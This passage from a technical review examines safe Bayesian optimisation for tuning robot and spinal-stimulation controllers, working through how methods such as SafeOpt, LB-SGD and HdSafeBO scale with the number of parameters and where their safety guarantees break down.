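| LB-SGD | Margins, slopes and curvatures | Guaranteed with high probability if the limits are correct |

### Are small steps safe steps?

A local method isn't necessarily safe, because even a small change to a working controller can violate a safety constraint. Suppose the starting controller clears its constraint by 1, but the margin falls with a slope of 50 in one direction, and performance improves in that same direction. The threshold is then 0.02 away. Under the worked example's model, typical slopes are around 5, which would put the threshold about 0.2 away.

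The cautious method with $\gamma = 0.5$ allows steps of 0.107, more than five times the safe distance. Its first trials are random points on the surface of a ball of that radius. The unsafe share of the surface falls from 44 per cent with two parameters to 29 per cent with ten and 3 per cent with a hundred, because a random direction in a large space is nearly at right angles to the steep direction. So random steps are safer in high dimensions here, if there is just one steep direction. But once the search has found which way performance improves, it moves straight towards the threshold.

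SafeOpt also fails this test. With a length scale of 0.2, it certifies settings up to 0.094 away as safe. The correct length scale would be nearer 0.02, which gives a safe radius of 0.0094. A rule based only on distance cannot determine whether a step is small enough, because that depends on how quickly the constraint changes.

LB-SGD takes steepness into account. With a curvature limit of $M = 100$, its longest step is 0.05 for a slope of 5 and 0.009 for a slope of 50, so it stops well short of the threshold. But it has to run trials to measure the slope, and the safe distance for those trials depends on the slope itself, so the engineer has to supply an upper limit on the slope in advance. If that limit is 50, the first trials are 0.009 from the starting point and safe, but if it is 5, they are 0.05 away and some can land beyond the threshold.

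Starting with much smaller trials does not easily solve the problem, because noise hides the slope. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, a slope estimated from two trials 0.001 apart has a standard error of about 140. Reducing that error to 5 would take about 800 such pairs for a single direction.

### The starting controller

Local search improves the controller it starts from, and the result can be a poor local optimum. Trust-region methods deal with this by restarting elsewhere, which is how SCBO eventually converges to the global optimum in theory. A safe search can't restart this way unless the engineer has another safe seed. With only one, it can at best reach the local optimum around that seed.

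The usual reply is that robotics problems rarely start without prior knowledge. Fröhlich and colleagues point out that an initial controller can come from a model of the machine, a human demonstration, a similar task or a simulation. Stenger and colleagues recommend using any available model to choose the starting point, and suggest combining this with local or safe search. Müller and colleagues add that methods that only follow gradients already work well on many robot learning problems, so a local optimum is often good enough.

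This reply is convincing for fine-tuning, but weaker when the seed was chosen only because it was gentle, since the nearest local optimum may then be a poor one.

A high-performing seed may have little safety margin, because the best controllers often lie at a constraint, such as a motor limit. In the example with a slope of 5 and $M = 100$, cutting the starting margin from 1 to 0.1 reduces LB-SGD's longest step from 0.05 to 0.008. Trials that close together need about 43 times as many repeats to measure the slope equally well. An engineer may do better to start from a gentler controller, provided local search from there would still lead to the same peak.

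## Can simulators or learned representations reduce the number of parameters?

An engineer can run thousands of trials in a simulator at little expense and without breaking anything. These trials can identify which parts of the parameter space are worth searching, so the engineer can search only those on the real machine. Recordings of earlier movements or data from similar machines can also help narrow the search.

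### Narrowing the search range

Muni's 2021 workshop paper, *Opening the Black Box*, presented the SafeOpt-HD method. The method first runs a genetic algorithm in a simulation that takes little compute, keeping the best candidates, combining them and making random changes to find controllers that are safe and perform well. SafeOpt then searches only the regions where those controllers lie. The test problem was a quadrotor position controller with 48 parameters.

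There is no clear evidence that SafeOpt-HD was tested on a real quadrotor. The workshop abstract doesn't mention such a test, and neither do the project's web page, *Safe Policy Search in Higher Dimensions*, or Muni's CV. On the Future of Life Institute's profile page, *Aneri Muni*, Muni reports having "successfully deployed" SafeOpt-HD to optimise the controller but doesn't say whether the quadrotor was real, so the result is best treated as simulated.

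A narrower range can still contain unsafe settings. In the worked example with 48 parameters, a trial at the centre of a box certifies the whole box only if each side is at most 0.027 long, less than 3 per cent of the original range. SafeOpt therefore still has to expand its safe set, and the genetic algorithm gives it only a scattered group of controllers. Two random settings in a 48-dimensional unit cube are typically 2.8 apart, 30 times the safe radius. Muni's method generates additional settings to make this group less sparse.

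If the simulation is wrong, this approach mainly loses performance, because the search may leave out the best real controller or the intermediate settings needed to reach it safely. But a wrong simulation can't make SafeOpt certify an unsafe setting as safe, as long as SafeOpt's model uses only real measurements, its kernel is right and the seed is safe on the real machine.

Researchers have tested preselection on hardware, though without a safety guarantee. *Using Simulation to Improve Sample-Efficiency of Bayesian Optimization for Bipedal Robots* (Rai, Antonova and colleagues, 2018) describes how Cully and colleagues (2015) tuned 36 parameters of a six-legged robot by searching only among controllers that had done well in simulation. The search found working gaits in 12 to 15 trials, even after the robot was damaged. A six-legged robot is statically stable for much of its gait, so a bad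 controller is less dangerous for it than for a quadrotor.

*Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search in High-Dimensional Systems via Automatic Domain Selection* narrows the search range in a different way. It also tuned a 48-parameter quadrotor controller, in simulation and without safety constraints. The controller computes four motor commands from twelve state variables, which gives $4 \times 12 = 48$ gains.

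1. Record some flight data, here 50 seconds, and fit a probability distribution over linear models of the aircraft.
2. Draw many models from this distribution and calculate the linear–quadratic regulator for each.
3. Give each gain a range that matches how much it varied between these regulators.
4. Apply *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The search can practically ignore directions along which the gains hardly varied.

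The search started from a regulator that already kept the aircraft stable. Within 30 trials it consistently found better controllers than the regulator calculated from the simulator's true dynamics, while a standard method that searches 10 or 20 random combinations of the gains never did. This suggests that a model of the machine can identify useful directions that a random choice misses.

### Measuring similarity by behaviour

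A simulator can also change which settings the model treats as similar. Two walking controllers may have very different gains but produce nearly the same walk. An ordinary kernel treats them as unrelated, but a kernel based on simulated behaviour can treat them as similar.

Rai, Antonova and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Optimization Using Domain Knowledge on the ATRIAS Biped*, used such a kernel for a two-legged robot that weighs about 64 kilograms. They ran each controller briefly in simulation and scored every step. A step earned one point for pulling up the swinging leg far enough, one for keeping the centre of mass at a steady height and one for keeping the trunk at a steady angle, plus the average walking speed. They added up the steps and multiplied the total by the fraction of the simulation that the robot completed before falling. With $\phi(x)$ as this score, the kernel is

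$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(\phi(x)-\phi(x'))^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The Gaussian process now has one input, however many parameters the controller has. On the real robot, the search tuned controllers with five and nine parameters in fewer than ten trials. For a controller with 50 parameters, Rai and colleagues added a second input, an estimate of the simulator's error. They tested this version only in simulation, with promising results.

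Rai and colleagues (2018) also describe a neural network from their earlier work as an alternative to the hand-designed score. They simulated about half a million controllers and recorded how long the robot walked with each one, how much energy it used, the position of its centre of mass and the angle of its torso. They trained the network to predict these quantities from a controller's parameters, and the kernel compared controllers using the predictions.

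These searches favour controllers that walk in simulation but don't guarantee that any trial is safe. Using the same kernel in SafeOpt would be risky because controllers with the same simulated score have a correlation of 1. If one controller with a score of 10 walks well on the robot, the model predicts the same result, with no uncertainty, for every other controller with that score. SafeOpt would then certify them all as safe, including any that the simulator had scored wrongly.

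Rai and colleagues found controllers that take very rapid steps and stay upright in simulation but would very likely fall on hardware. The gait score ranks these controllers low, but a kernel based only on their simulated cost could treat them as similar to good ones.

The second input only partly solves this. After each trial, the program compares the gait score on the robot with the simulated one and fits a separate Gaussian process to the differences. Two controllers are now similar only if their simulated scores and their predicted errors are both similar. However, the separate process uses an ordinary kernel over all 50 parameters, so its predicted error returns to zero a few length scales from any trial. Rai and colleagues intended this, so that after one failure the search could still try distant controllers with good simulated scores. A safe search using the same model would be relying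 on the simulator to be right in regions where no controller has been tested on the robot.

### Adding simulated trials to the model

Another option is to treat simulated trials as extra data. Rai and colleagues cite work by Marco and colleagues (2017) that used simulation as a second source of noisy measurements. They caution that the engineer must carefully choose how much weight to give simulated data, especially when the simulation differs a lot from the hardware. *Multi-task* optimisation handles this by modelling the simulated and real scores with a single Gaussian process, whose kernel includes a correlation $c$ between them. A safe version certifies settings using the lower bound on the real score.

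The worked example shows how much depends on $c$. Suppose the engineer has simulated the whole space, so the simulated score $s(x)$ is known everywhere. Before any real trial, the model's mean for the real score is $c\,s(x)$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. With $\beta = 2$, simulation alone certifies a setting if

$$c\,s(x) \ge 2\sqrt{1-c^2}.$$

For a simulated score of 1, this requires a correlation of at least 0.89. A simulator with that correlation could certify settings anywhere in the space, regardless of the number of parameters.

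With a weaker simulator, the search still needs real trials but can take larger steps. If $c = 0.8$ and both the simulation and a real trial at the seed give a score of 1, the safe radius is 0.95 length scales wherever the simulated score stays at 1, compared with 0.47 without the simulator. With ten parameters, the larger radius reduces the covering count from 7 billion trials to about 6 million, although the count still grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

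If an engineer overestimates $c$, the test will certify unsafe settings as safe more often than intended. If the engineer enters 0.95 and the true correlation is 0.8, a setting that only just passes the test has a 19 per cent chance of being unsafe instead of the intended 2.3 per cent. Estimating $c$ precisely takes many real trials. If 20 independent comparisons give an estimate of 0.8, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.92. In a safe search, those comparisons must also come from the region around the seed. A simulator may well be accurate there but wrong near instability, where motors reach their limits and feet slip.

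### Learning the prior from earlier tasks

In *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Rothfuss and colleagues (2022) learn the Gaussian process prior from existing data instead of designing it by hand. They choose among priors by measuring how reliable the resulting uncertainty estimates are. The engineer then doesn't have to guess a length scale for each parameter.

A learned prior can replace length scales that an engineer has set very short out of caution, although it doesn't reduce the number of parameters. If the data justify doubling every length scale, the safe radius doubles too, which divides the covering count for ten parameters by about 1,000.

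The new machine has to resemble the earlier ones, and the strength of the evidence from those machines depends on how many there were rather than how many trials each had. For example, an engineer might use the shortest length scale found on ten earlier machines. If the eleventh comes from the same population, there is a 1 in 11 chance that its true length scale is shorter, so the model would be too confident from the start, even with perfect data from the first ten.

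### How HdSafeBO works

Wei and colleagues' method, HdSafeBO, combines a learned representation with local search. It also relaxes the definition of safety, which is much of the reason it can handle large problems.

1. An *encoder* converts every tested setting into a point in a smaller space, called the latent space.
2. The program fits one Gaussian process to performance and another to safety in the latent space.
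3. It places a trust region like SCBO's around the best safe setting found so far.
4. It discards every candidate in the box whose *upper* confidence bound for safety is below the threshold.
5. It picks from the remaining candidates by Thompson sampling on the performance model. In the main experiments, each round picked ten settings.
6. A *decoder* converts the chosen points back into full settings for the machine to run.

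The program counts an unsafe result as a failure when it adjusts the size of the box. If the box shrinks to its minimum size, the program resets it to its initial size and keeps all the data.

### Safety judged by an optimistic bound

SafeOpt tests a setting only if the setting would be safe even when the function is as bad as the lower bound allows. HdSafeBO needs the setting to be safe only when the function is as good as the upper bound allows. Wei and colleagues require each trial to be safe with a probability of at least $\alpha$, and they prove that the upper-bound test achieves this if

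$$\Phi(\beta) \le 1 - \alpha,$$

where $\Phi(\beta)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $\beta$. The proof assumes that the safety function is a random draw from the model.

| Required probability of safety, $\alpha$ | Largest $\beta$ allowed | Test applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 2 | upper bound |
| 16% | 1 | upper bound |
| 50% | 0 | mean |
| 84% | −1 | lower bound |
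| 97.7% | −2 | lower bound |

The upper bound is therefore allowed only if the required probability is below one half. To require a probability above one half, the engineer has to make $\beta$ negative, which turns the upper bound into a lower bound. The last row is SafeOpt's test with the usual multiplier of 2.

Wei and colleagues set $\beta = 2$ in all their main experiments. The theorem then guarantees only that each trial has at least a 2.3 per cent chance of being safe. Most trials can be much safer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

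In the worked example, SafeOpt allows only points within 0.094 of a trial that scored 1, while HdSafeBO's optimistic test allows all points except those within 0.094 of a trial that scored −1. By the covering calculation, ruling out a whole ten-parameter cube would take at least 7 billion failures, so the optimistic test excludes very little when there are many parameters and the length scale is short.

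The paper's experiments give mixed evidence on how much the test contributes to safety. On a simulated muscle-control task, removing the test led to more unsafe trials early in the search. But results were similar for values of $\beta$ from 0 to 16, even though at 16 the test excludes only settings whose mean is more than 16 standard deviations below the threshold. That similarity is hard to explain if the test is an important source of safety.

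A second theorem limits the total violation, which adds up how far below the threshold each unsafe trial falls. For $T$ trials, the expected total is at most

$$(1-\alpha)\sqrt{C_1\,T\,\beta_T^c\,\gamma_T},$$

where $\beta_T^c$ is the square of the multiplier that Srinivas and colleagues derived for a finite set of settings, and $C_1$ depends on the noise. Take 500 trials, a million candidates, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and $\delta = 0.01$. If nearly all the trials are uncorrelated, as is typical with many parameters, the bound is about 7,700. That is an average of 15 prior standard deviations per trial, far more than any plausible violation. Wei and colleagues argue that the trust region lowers $\gamma_T$ by confining the search to a smaller space, which would tighten the bound.

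### When the guarantee survives the embedding

The safety model works in the latent space, but the machine runs the decoded setting. Wei and colleagues prove that the safety guarantee also holds for the decoded settings if the kernel depends only on distance and the embedding is *isometric*, which means that any two latent points are exactly as far apart as the settings they decode to. Under these conditions, the Gaussian process makes the same predictions in both spaces.

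An isometric embedding, which preserves all distances, can't map an entire high-dimensional space into fewer dimensions. With 1,000 parameters, 1,001 settings can all be the same distance from one another. A 50-dimensional space can hold at most 51 such points, so some distances must change. An exact isometry is possible only if the settings of interest already lie on a lower-dimensional surface. The search is then confined to that surface and can't find a better controller elsewhere.

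PCA projects settings onto a flat surface. Distances within the surface are exact, and every setting the search proposes lies on it, but the initial settings may not. Suppose an initial setting scores 1 and differs from an untested point on the surface by 1.5 length scales in a discarded direction. PCA maps both to the same latent point, so without noise the model is certain that the untested point is safe. Under the worked example's full model, that point has a 37 per cent chance of being unsafe. Wei and colleagues consider PCA suitable if it keeps more components than the function's effective dimension, but those components must also include the directions that matter for safety.

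A neural network can learn a curved surface, but it preserves distances only approximately. For one task, Wei and colleagues used a type of autoencoder trained to preserve distances. On 10,000 data points, the correlation between original and latent distances was 0.97, compared with 0.89 for a conventional autoencoder. Even with a high correlation, the network may have moved some pairs of points too close together. If the latent distance between two settings is 20 per cent too short, SafeOpt's usual test would certify a setting with a 6 per cent chance of being unsafe, instead of 2.3 per cent. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect embedding can lead to unsafe trials, and they recommend checking its distances before the search begins.

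### Experiments in simulation

Wei and colleagues say HdSafeBO is suitable for problems with a few hundred to several thousand dimensions. The table shows how many dimensions remained after the embedding.

| Problem | Original dimensions | Latent dimensions | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic functions | 1,000 | 50 | PCA |
| Muscle control | 3,575 | 325 | PCA |
| Spinal stimulation | 17 settings, converted to 728 pixels | 16 | Autoencoder |

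By the covering calculation, SafeOpt would need at least $10^{17}$ trials even in the smallest latent space, which has 16 dimensions. HdSafeBO's results therefore depend on local search and the weaker safety requirement as well as the embedding.

Wei and colleagues designed the synthetic functions, each with 40 effective dimensions, to satisfy HdSafeBO's assumptions. Each run had 500 trials, including 200 initial points, and the results are averages over 100 runs. HdSafeBO reached a score of 3.96, while the best of five other methods reached 3.07. 81 per cent of HdSafeBO's trials were safe, compared with 77 to 78 per cent for the others, and its total violation was 27, compared with 37 to 40. SafeOpt couldn't expand its safe set from the initial points.

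The difference in safety is small. If the functions have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, a random setting has a 77 per cent chance of scoring above the safety threshold of −0.75, so the other methods were about as safe as random choice. If the 81 per cent includes the initial points, about 83 per cent of the settings that HdSafeBO chose itself were safe, and it had roughly a quarter fewer failures than random choice would have had.

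The other methods improved only slightly when they searched the same 50-dimensional latent space, which suggests that reducing the number of parameters to 50 isn't enough on its own.

In the muscle-control task, a simulated hand had to turn a bottle upright and hold it steady. The safety constraint limited the speed at which a dropped bottle could land. A linear controller computed the activity of 55 muscles from 65 observations, so it had $55 \times 65 = 3{,}575$ parameters. Muscles tend to work in groups, so Wei and colleagues applied PCA to recorded muscle activity and kept five patterns. This reduced the controller to $5 \times 65 = 325$ parameters.

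None of the other methods improved the controller in the full space. Some did in the reduced space, but less efficiently than HdSafeBO and with more unsafe trials. The recordings came from a reinforcement learning agent that had trained on the simulated hand for 150,000 steps. An engineer with a real robot would need a similar source of data before starting the safe search. The safety limit was also fairly lenient, because it equalled the average landing speed under random sampling.

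Wei and colleagues also tested a problem with only six latent dimensions, in which the search had to generate thick handwritten digits that an image classifier could still recognise. HdSafeBO's total violation was 63 per cent lower than SCBO's, and it found slightly better images. This larger advantage suggests that the method avoids unsafe settings better when the latent space is small.

### Spinal stimulation in a patient

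The most practical evidence comes from a paraplegic patient with a 16-electrode array implanted at the spinal cord. The search had to find stimulation settings that activated one muscle group without activating others. Each setting consists of 17 numbers, 16 for the roles of the electrodes and one for the strength of the current. Wei and colleagues converted each setting into a map of the electric field with $52 \times 14 = 728$ pixels, then trained the autoencoder to compress the map to 16 numbers. The latent space is therefore hardly smaller than the original. Its main benefit is that it is continuous, so settings with similar electric fields lie close together.

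The first test of HdSafeBO used a computer model of the spinal cord, in which nearly half of the possible settings were safe. HdSafeBO performed best and had the highest share of safe trials among the methods compared.

The patient study began with 132 trials of settings commonly used in therapy. Another 504 trials followed over one month. HdSafeBO recommended the settings for 441 of these, and the therapist chose the rest. Selectivity improved for seven of the eight target muscles. The patient and therapists rated three of HdSafeBO's settings as unsafe. These caused large leg movements but no pain or physical damage.

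Three unsafe settings in 441 is a rate of 0.7 per cent. The theorem can't explain this low rate, because with $\beta = 2$ it would have allowed about 431 unsafe trials. The clinical restrictions are a more likely reason. Wei and colleagues tested only electrode configurations consistent with clinical experience, and the 132 initial trials gave the model data from established settings. They warn that HdSafeBO could make more unsafe choices on a completely unexplored problem.

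The earlier StageOpt study on a tetraplegic patient used a conservative lower bound and had no unsafe patterns in 564 trials. The patients, electrodes and target movements were different, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two methods, but it shows that spinal stimulation doesn't always require an optimistic search.

### Which applications could accept this kind of safety?

SafeOpt's theorem limits the chance of any failure during the whole run, while HdSafeBO's applies to each trial separately. If each trial had an 81 per cent chance of being safe, as in the synthetic test, the chance of 100 trials without a failure would be less than one in a billion. A 99 per cent chance of 100 safe trials requires about 99.99 per cent safety per trial, or $\beta = -3.7$ in HdSafeBO's formula.

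An engineer could choose that value, but the search would then have the same problem as SafeOpt. Even with $\beta = -2$ and 16 latent dimensions, a trial one standard deviation above the threshold certifies as safe only about 1/700,000 of the volume of a box with side 0.2, so random candidates in the box would almost never pass the test.

The optimistic version suits problems where most settings in the range are already safe and failures are mild and reversible. Supervised nerve stimulation can meet these conditions if clinicians limit the current and can stop a trial at once. A robot hand that may drop a plastic bottle and a walking robot on a safety harness can also meet them. In such cases, being able to tune more parameters may justify a few failures.

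This approach doesn't suit a machine that a single failure could destroy. If each trial had an 81 per cent chance of being safe, 100 quadrotor flights would include about 19 crashes. Even at the 0.7 per cent failure rate from the patient study, the chance of at least one crash in 100 flights would be about 50 per cent.

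## Do smoother models make high-dimensional safe search possible?

The covering counts assume that the length scale stays at 0.2 however many parameters the controller has. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation long relied on similar assumptions, and many researchers believed that without special structure it stopped working at about 20 parameters. Since 2024, several groups have shown that Bayesian optimisation with a plain Gaussian process can tune hundreds or thousands of parameters if the model expects smoother functions as parameters are added. If the same change worked for safe search, it could handle many more parameters than the covering counts suggest.

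### Why the length scale should grow with √d

Two random settings in a unit cube are typically $\sqrt{d/6}$ apart. With a length scale of 0.2, settings that far apart have a correlation of 0.016 with two parameters and about one in a billion with ten, so the model then treats nearly all settings as unrelated. In *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024) give an example with a length scale of 0.5 and 24 parameters. After 5,000 evenly spread trials, they could not distinguish the model's information gain from that of 5,000 independent quantities.

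A length scale proportional to $\sqrt d$ cancels the growth in distance. Hvarfner and colleagues put this into the prior for each parameter's length scale,

$$\ln \ell_i \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\sqrt{2} + \tfrac12 \ln d,\; 3\right).$$

The most likely length scale under this prior is about $0.2\sqrt d$, which is 0.65 with ten parameters and 16 with 6,392. The program then adjusts each length scale to fit the data, so a parameter that matters a lot can get a shorter length scale.

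Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Standard Gaussian Process Can Be Excellent for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, also found a numerical problem. Software usually fits length scales by starting from a default value and following the gradient of the likelihood. If the tested settings are many length scales apart, the gradient is too small for the computer to represent, and the length scale stays at the default. Xu and colleagues solved this by starting the length scale at $\sqrt d$. They tested 11 benchmarks with 30 to 388 parameters. With the default starting value, the squared exponential kernel did well up to 180 parameters and badly above that. With the new one, it came close to the best methods on all 11. The Matérn kernel did well even with the default.

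This numerical problem matters less for safe search, because engineers usually fix the length scales in advance and the first trials lie close together.

### Results without safety constraints

Hvarfner and colleagues tested their prior on five tasks with 124 to 6,392 parameters. It came first or second on each, and clearly first on the largest, a simulated humanoid robot. None of these searches had to avoid unsafe trials. One task was the vehicle design problem from Eriksson and Poloczek's tests, but in Xu and colleagues' version, breaking a constraint only lowered the score.

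*We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the extreme case of smoothness, a linear model. With 1,000 trials per run, it matched the best methods on tasks with 60 to 6,392 parameters. This is surprising because a linear function of 6,392 parameters has 6,393 unknowns, far more than 1,000 trials can determine.

The linear model worked only after Doumont and colleagues mapped the settings onto a sphere before fitting it. Without this step, a linear model predicts that the best settings lie on the boundary of the search space, and on two tasks the search tested almost only corners, where every parameter is at its upper or lower limit. With the mapping, the search tested interior points on one of these tasks, but on the vehicle problem it still put about 75 per cent of the parameters at their limits. On a real machine, a typical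 trial would set most of the controller gains to extreme values.

Trust regions need a similar correction. Tang and Paulson (2026), in *Rethinking Trust Region Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*, point out that distances inside a box of side $L$ grow like $L\sqrt d$, so a small box doesn't by itself keep settings correlated. They made the prior length scale proportional to $L\sqrt d$ and outperformed TuRBO on test functions with 50 and 100 parameters and on a 60-parameter path-planning task. A length scale proportional to $\sqrt d$ alone hardly improved on TuRBO, probably because the model was too smooth for small boxes.

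A safe search couldn't adopt the $L\sqrt d$ rule directly. The size of the box depends on how well the search is going, so a few successful trials would double the length scale, and with it the safe radius, even though the engineer had learned nothing new about how quickly the safety constraint can change.

### How much of the gain comes from local search

The benchmark results don't show that the smooth models were accurate over the whole space. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025) argue in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* that success at around 1,000 parameters comes from local search rather than from a well-fitted model. Hvarfner's group, for example, started half of its search for each new trial from randomly changed versions of the best setting so far. Papenmeier and colleagues found that the program increasingly picks candidates generated this way as parameters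 are added.

Doumont and colleagues found a similar gap between prediction and optimisation. They fitted models to 400 evenly spread settings and tested them on another 100, and the linear models generally predicted less accurately than an ordinary kernel. When they used 400 settings from a search and predicted the next 100 that the search chose, all the models had similar errors, including the plain linear model, which was a poor optimiser. Good benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence bounds are right, and a safe search depends on those bounds.

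Searching close to tested settings doesn't make the trials safe either. Hvarfner and colleagues proved that when the model has almost no information beyond the tested settings, maximising expected improvement selects a setting close to the best one so far. In the worked example, if the best score is 1, expected improvement is highest about 0.9 length scales away, but the safe radius is only 0.47. Under the model, a setting about 0.9 length scales away has an 18 per cent chance of being unsafe.

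### A longer length scale in the worked example

Suppose the length scale in the worked example grows with $\sqrt d$ from its value of 0.2 for two parameters,

$$\ell = 0.2\sqrt{d/2}.$$

With ten parameters it is 0.45, and the safe radius rises from 0.094 to 0.21. The minimum number of trials needed to cover the cube falls from 7 billion to about 2 million. At one minute per flight, that is four years of continuous flying instead of 13,000. The number still grows exponentially, roughly quadrupling with each added parameter.

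The gain is larger for a search that follows a known safe direction. The safe radius now grows with $\sqrt d$, as does the distance from the centre of the cube to a corner, so the search needs the same 8 steps for any number of parameters as it does for two.

Rigorous confidence bounds also improve, but not enough to make the search practical. With ten parameters, the corner argument shows that a function that stays one prior standard deviation from the prior mean has an RKHS norm of at least 22, compared with 32 before. With $\beta$ equal to that norm, the safe radius is at most 0.021, and covering the cube takes at least $3 \times 10^{16}$ trials.

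These improvements are real only if the machine's behaviour fits the assumption. Under the scaled model, the typical slope along each axis shrinks as parameters are added, so the steepest slope stays at about 7 with ten parameters instead of rising to 16. Such shrinking is plausible when many parameters share a job, like the thousands of weights in a humanoid's controller. It is less plausible when an engineer adds eight gains to a controller that already has two. For example, a quadrotor's horizontal gains can still cause just as much overshoot when its vertical gains are tuned too.

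An ordinary optimiser can recover from this mistake. Hvarfner and colleagues also tested functions where only four or six of up to 1,000 parameters mattered, the opposite of what their prior assumes. The search still performed well because it could adjust each length scale as results came in. A safe search, however, may have to make an unsafe trial to get the result that would correct the model.

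### When the function is rougher than the model assumes

Suppose an engineer uses the scaled length scale of 0.45 for ten parameters, but the true length scale is still 0.2. After a noiseless trial scores 1, the engineer's model certifies a setting 0.21 away as safe. Under that model, the setting has the usual 2.3 per cent chance of being unsafe. Under the true length scale, the correlation between the two settings is only 0.57. The new setting then has a mean of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.82, so its chance of being unsafe is 24 per cent.

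The error grows with the number of parameters, because the scaled length scale gets further from the true one.

| Parameters | Scaled length scale | Safe radius | Trials to cover the cube (at least) | Chance that an edge setting is unsafe if the true length scale is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 36 | 2.3% |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 640 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 2 million | 24% |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.30 | $10^{12}$ | 36% |
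| 50 | 1.00 | 0.47 | $10^{29}$ | 48% |

Because SafeOpt favours edge settings, these risks add up quickly. With ten parameters, testing one edge setting along each axis would give a 94 per cent chance of at least one unsafe trial, compared with the 21 per cent the engineer would have expected.

A larger norm bound $B$ can't repair the certificate. Fiedler and colleagues point out that even with the right type of kernel, the wrong length scale can put the true function outside the model's function space. For squared exponential kernels, a single bump with a length scale of 0.2 has an infinite norm under any kernel whose length scale is at least $\sqrt2$ times as long. With four parameters, the scaled length scale reaches that ratio.

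Their one-parameter experiments show the effect in an actual search. They gave Real-β-SafeOpt a length scale four times too long and a permitted failure rate of 1 per cent. The paper reports safety violations in 12.57 per cent of all runs, but in only 9.43 per cent of runs on the worst function. The two figures can't both be right, since an average can't exceed the worst case, but either is far above 1 per cent. Using the wrong type of kernel with the correct length scale made almost no difference. LoSBO doesn't use the length scale to certify settings, so it could safely choose its trials with a smooth model, although the Lipschitz constant would still limit the size of each step.

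Another way to handle a wrong length scale is to correct the bounds during the search. *Online conformal prediction* does this by making the bounds more cautious after errors and less cautious after successes. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) applies it to safe search and compares it with SafeOpt over 50 trials, giving both methods the wrong kernel width. SafeOpt found better settings but violated the safety requirement. The corrected method kept the share of unsafe trials below its target and reached about 87.5 per cent of the best possible performance. But its guarantee only limits the rate of unsafe trials, so a target of 10 per cent would allow five out of 50.

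No published study seems to have tested $\sqrt d$ scaling in a search that had to keep every trial safe. The closest recent work is *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which tunes settings of a mobile network antenna, such as its tilt and beamwidth. It also tested different length scales in its own method and a version of SafeOpt. With a longer length scale, both searches explored more, but the wider safe region also raised the risk of choosing unsafe settings. This agrees with the calculation above, but a test with so few parameters can't show whether real controllers become smooth enough for the scaling to be safe.

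### Can safe trials reveal the right length scale?

A safe search collects its first data around the seed, where a good controller may behave very differently from one near instability. Even if the function looks smooth there, those data may therefore be a poor basis for lengthening an initially short length scale.

The idealised quadrotor with a wall 20 centimetres beyond its target is an extreme example. Suppose the seed is $k_1 = 1$, $k_2 = 3$. The aircraft doesn't overshoot as long as $k_2 \ge 2\sqrt{k_1}$, so the engineer can raise $k_1$ to 2.25 or lower $k_2$ to 2 and measure zero overshoot every time. A program fitting a length scale to these results would choose the longest one allowed. But the trials around the seed give no sign that lowering $k_2$ to 1 causes an overshoot of 16 centimetres, or that lowering it to 0.5 causes one of 44 centimetres.

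Even if the function is equally rough everywhere, a few trials can't determine a separate length scale for each parameter. Tang, Muthyala and Paulson (2026), in *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*, explain why. The data affect the fit only through the distances between pairs of tested settings, and ten trials give 45 pairs. With more than 45 parameters, it is always possible to change the length scales and fit the data exactly as well. The changed model can make different predictions at untested settings, so it could certify a different safe set. Using a prior to choose between these models makes the certificate depend on the prior rather than on trials.

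More trials don't necessarily solve this, because many combinations of length scales can still fit almost equally well. Tang and colleagues generated functions with a true length scale of 1 for every parameter. With 50 and 100 parameters, a standard fitting routine that estimated a separate length scale for each parameter returned values that averaged well above 1. Overestimates like these are dangerous in a safe search because they make the model assume the function is smoother than it is, which can lead the search to treat unsafe settings as safe.

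They therefore fit a single length scale for all parameters, which makes the model *isotropic*. In the same test, the estimate stayed close to 1. The isotropic model often improved ordinary Bayesian optimisation, even on functions whose parameters had different length scales. Fitting separate length scales worked better when those differences were very large.

The worked example with ten parameters suggests why sharing a length scale across parameters helps. Suppose the engineer wants to know whether the length scale is 0.2 or 0.45, and the true value is 0.2. The engineer tests one setting along each axis at a distance of 0.094, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. If each parameter has its own length scale, only one result provides evidence about it, and that result still looks consistent with 0.45 about two thirds of the time. If all ten parameters share one length scale, the ten results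 together rule out 0.45 about nine times in ten.

However, a shared length scale can hide one sensitive gain among nine insensitive ones. If the fitted length scale is 0.45 but one gain has a true length scale of 0.2, the model certifies as safe a change of 0.21 in that gain that actually has a 24 per cent chance of being unsafe. Averaging over the parameters makes an ordinary optimiser somewhat less efficient, but a safe search has to allow for the most sensitive parameter.

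So the engineer needs evidence from outside the search, such as a simulation that reproduces the behaviour near instability or recordings from similar machines.

### Models other than Gaussian processes

Stenger and colleagues report that most work on controller tuning with Bayesian optimisation uses Gaussian processes. Predicting the score at an untested setting requires some assumption about how scores change with distance, whatever the model, so using one without a length scale would not avoid the problem.

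In a plain linear model, the slope is the same everywhere. Suppose the safety margin along one axis is $1 - 50s^2$ at a distance $s$ from the seed, and two noiseless trials at $s = 0$ and $s = 0.05$ give margins of 1 and 0.875. The model extends the line through these two points with no uncertainty, so it certifies every setting out to $s = 0.4$, although the true margin reaches zero at $s = 0.14$. The properties that let a linear model optimise thousands of parameters also make it dangerous as the only source of safety certificates, unless the safety function is close to linear.

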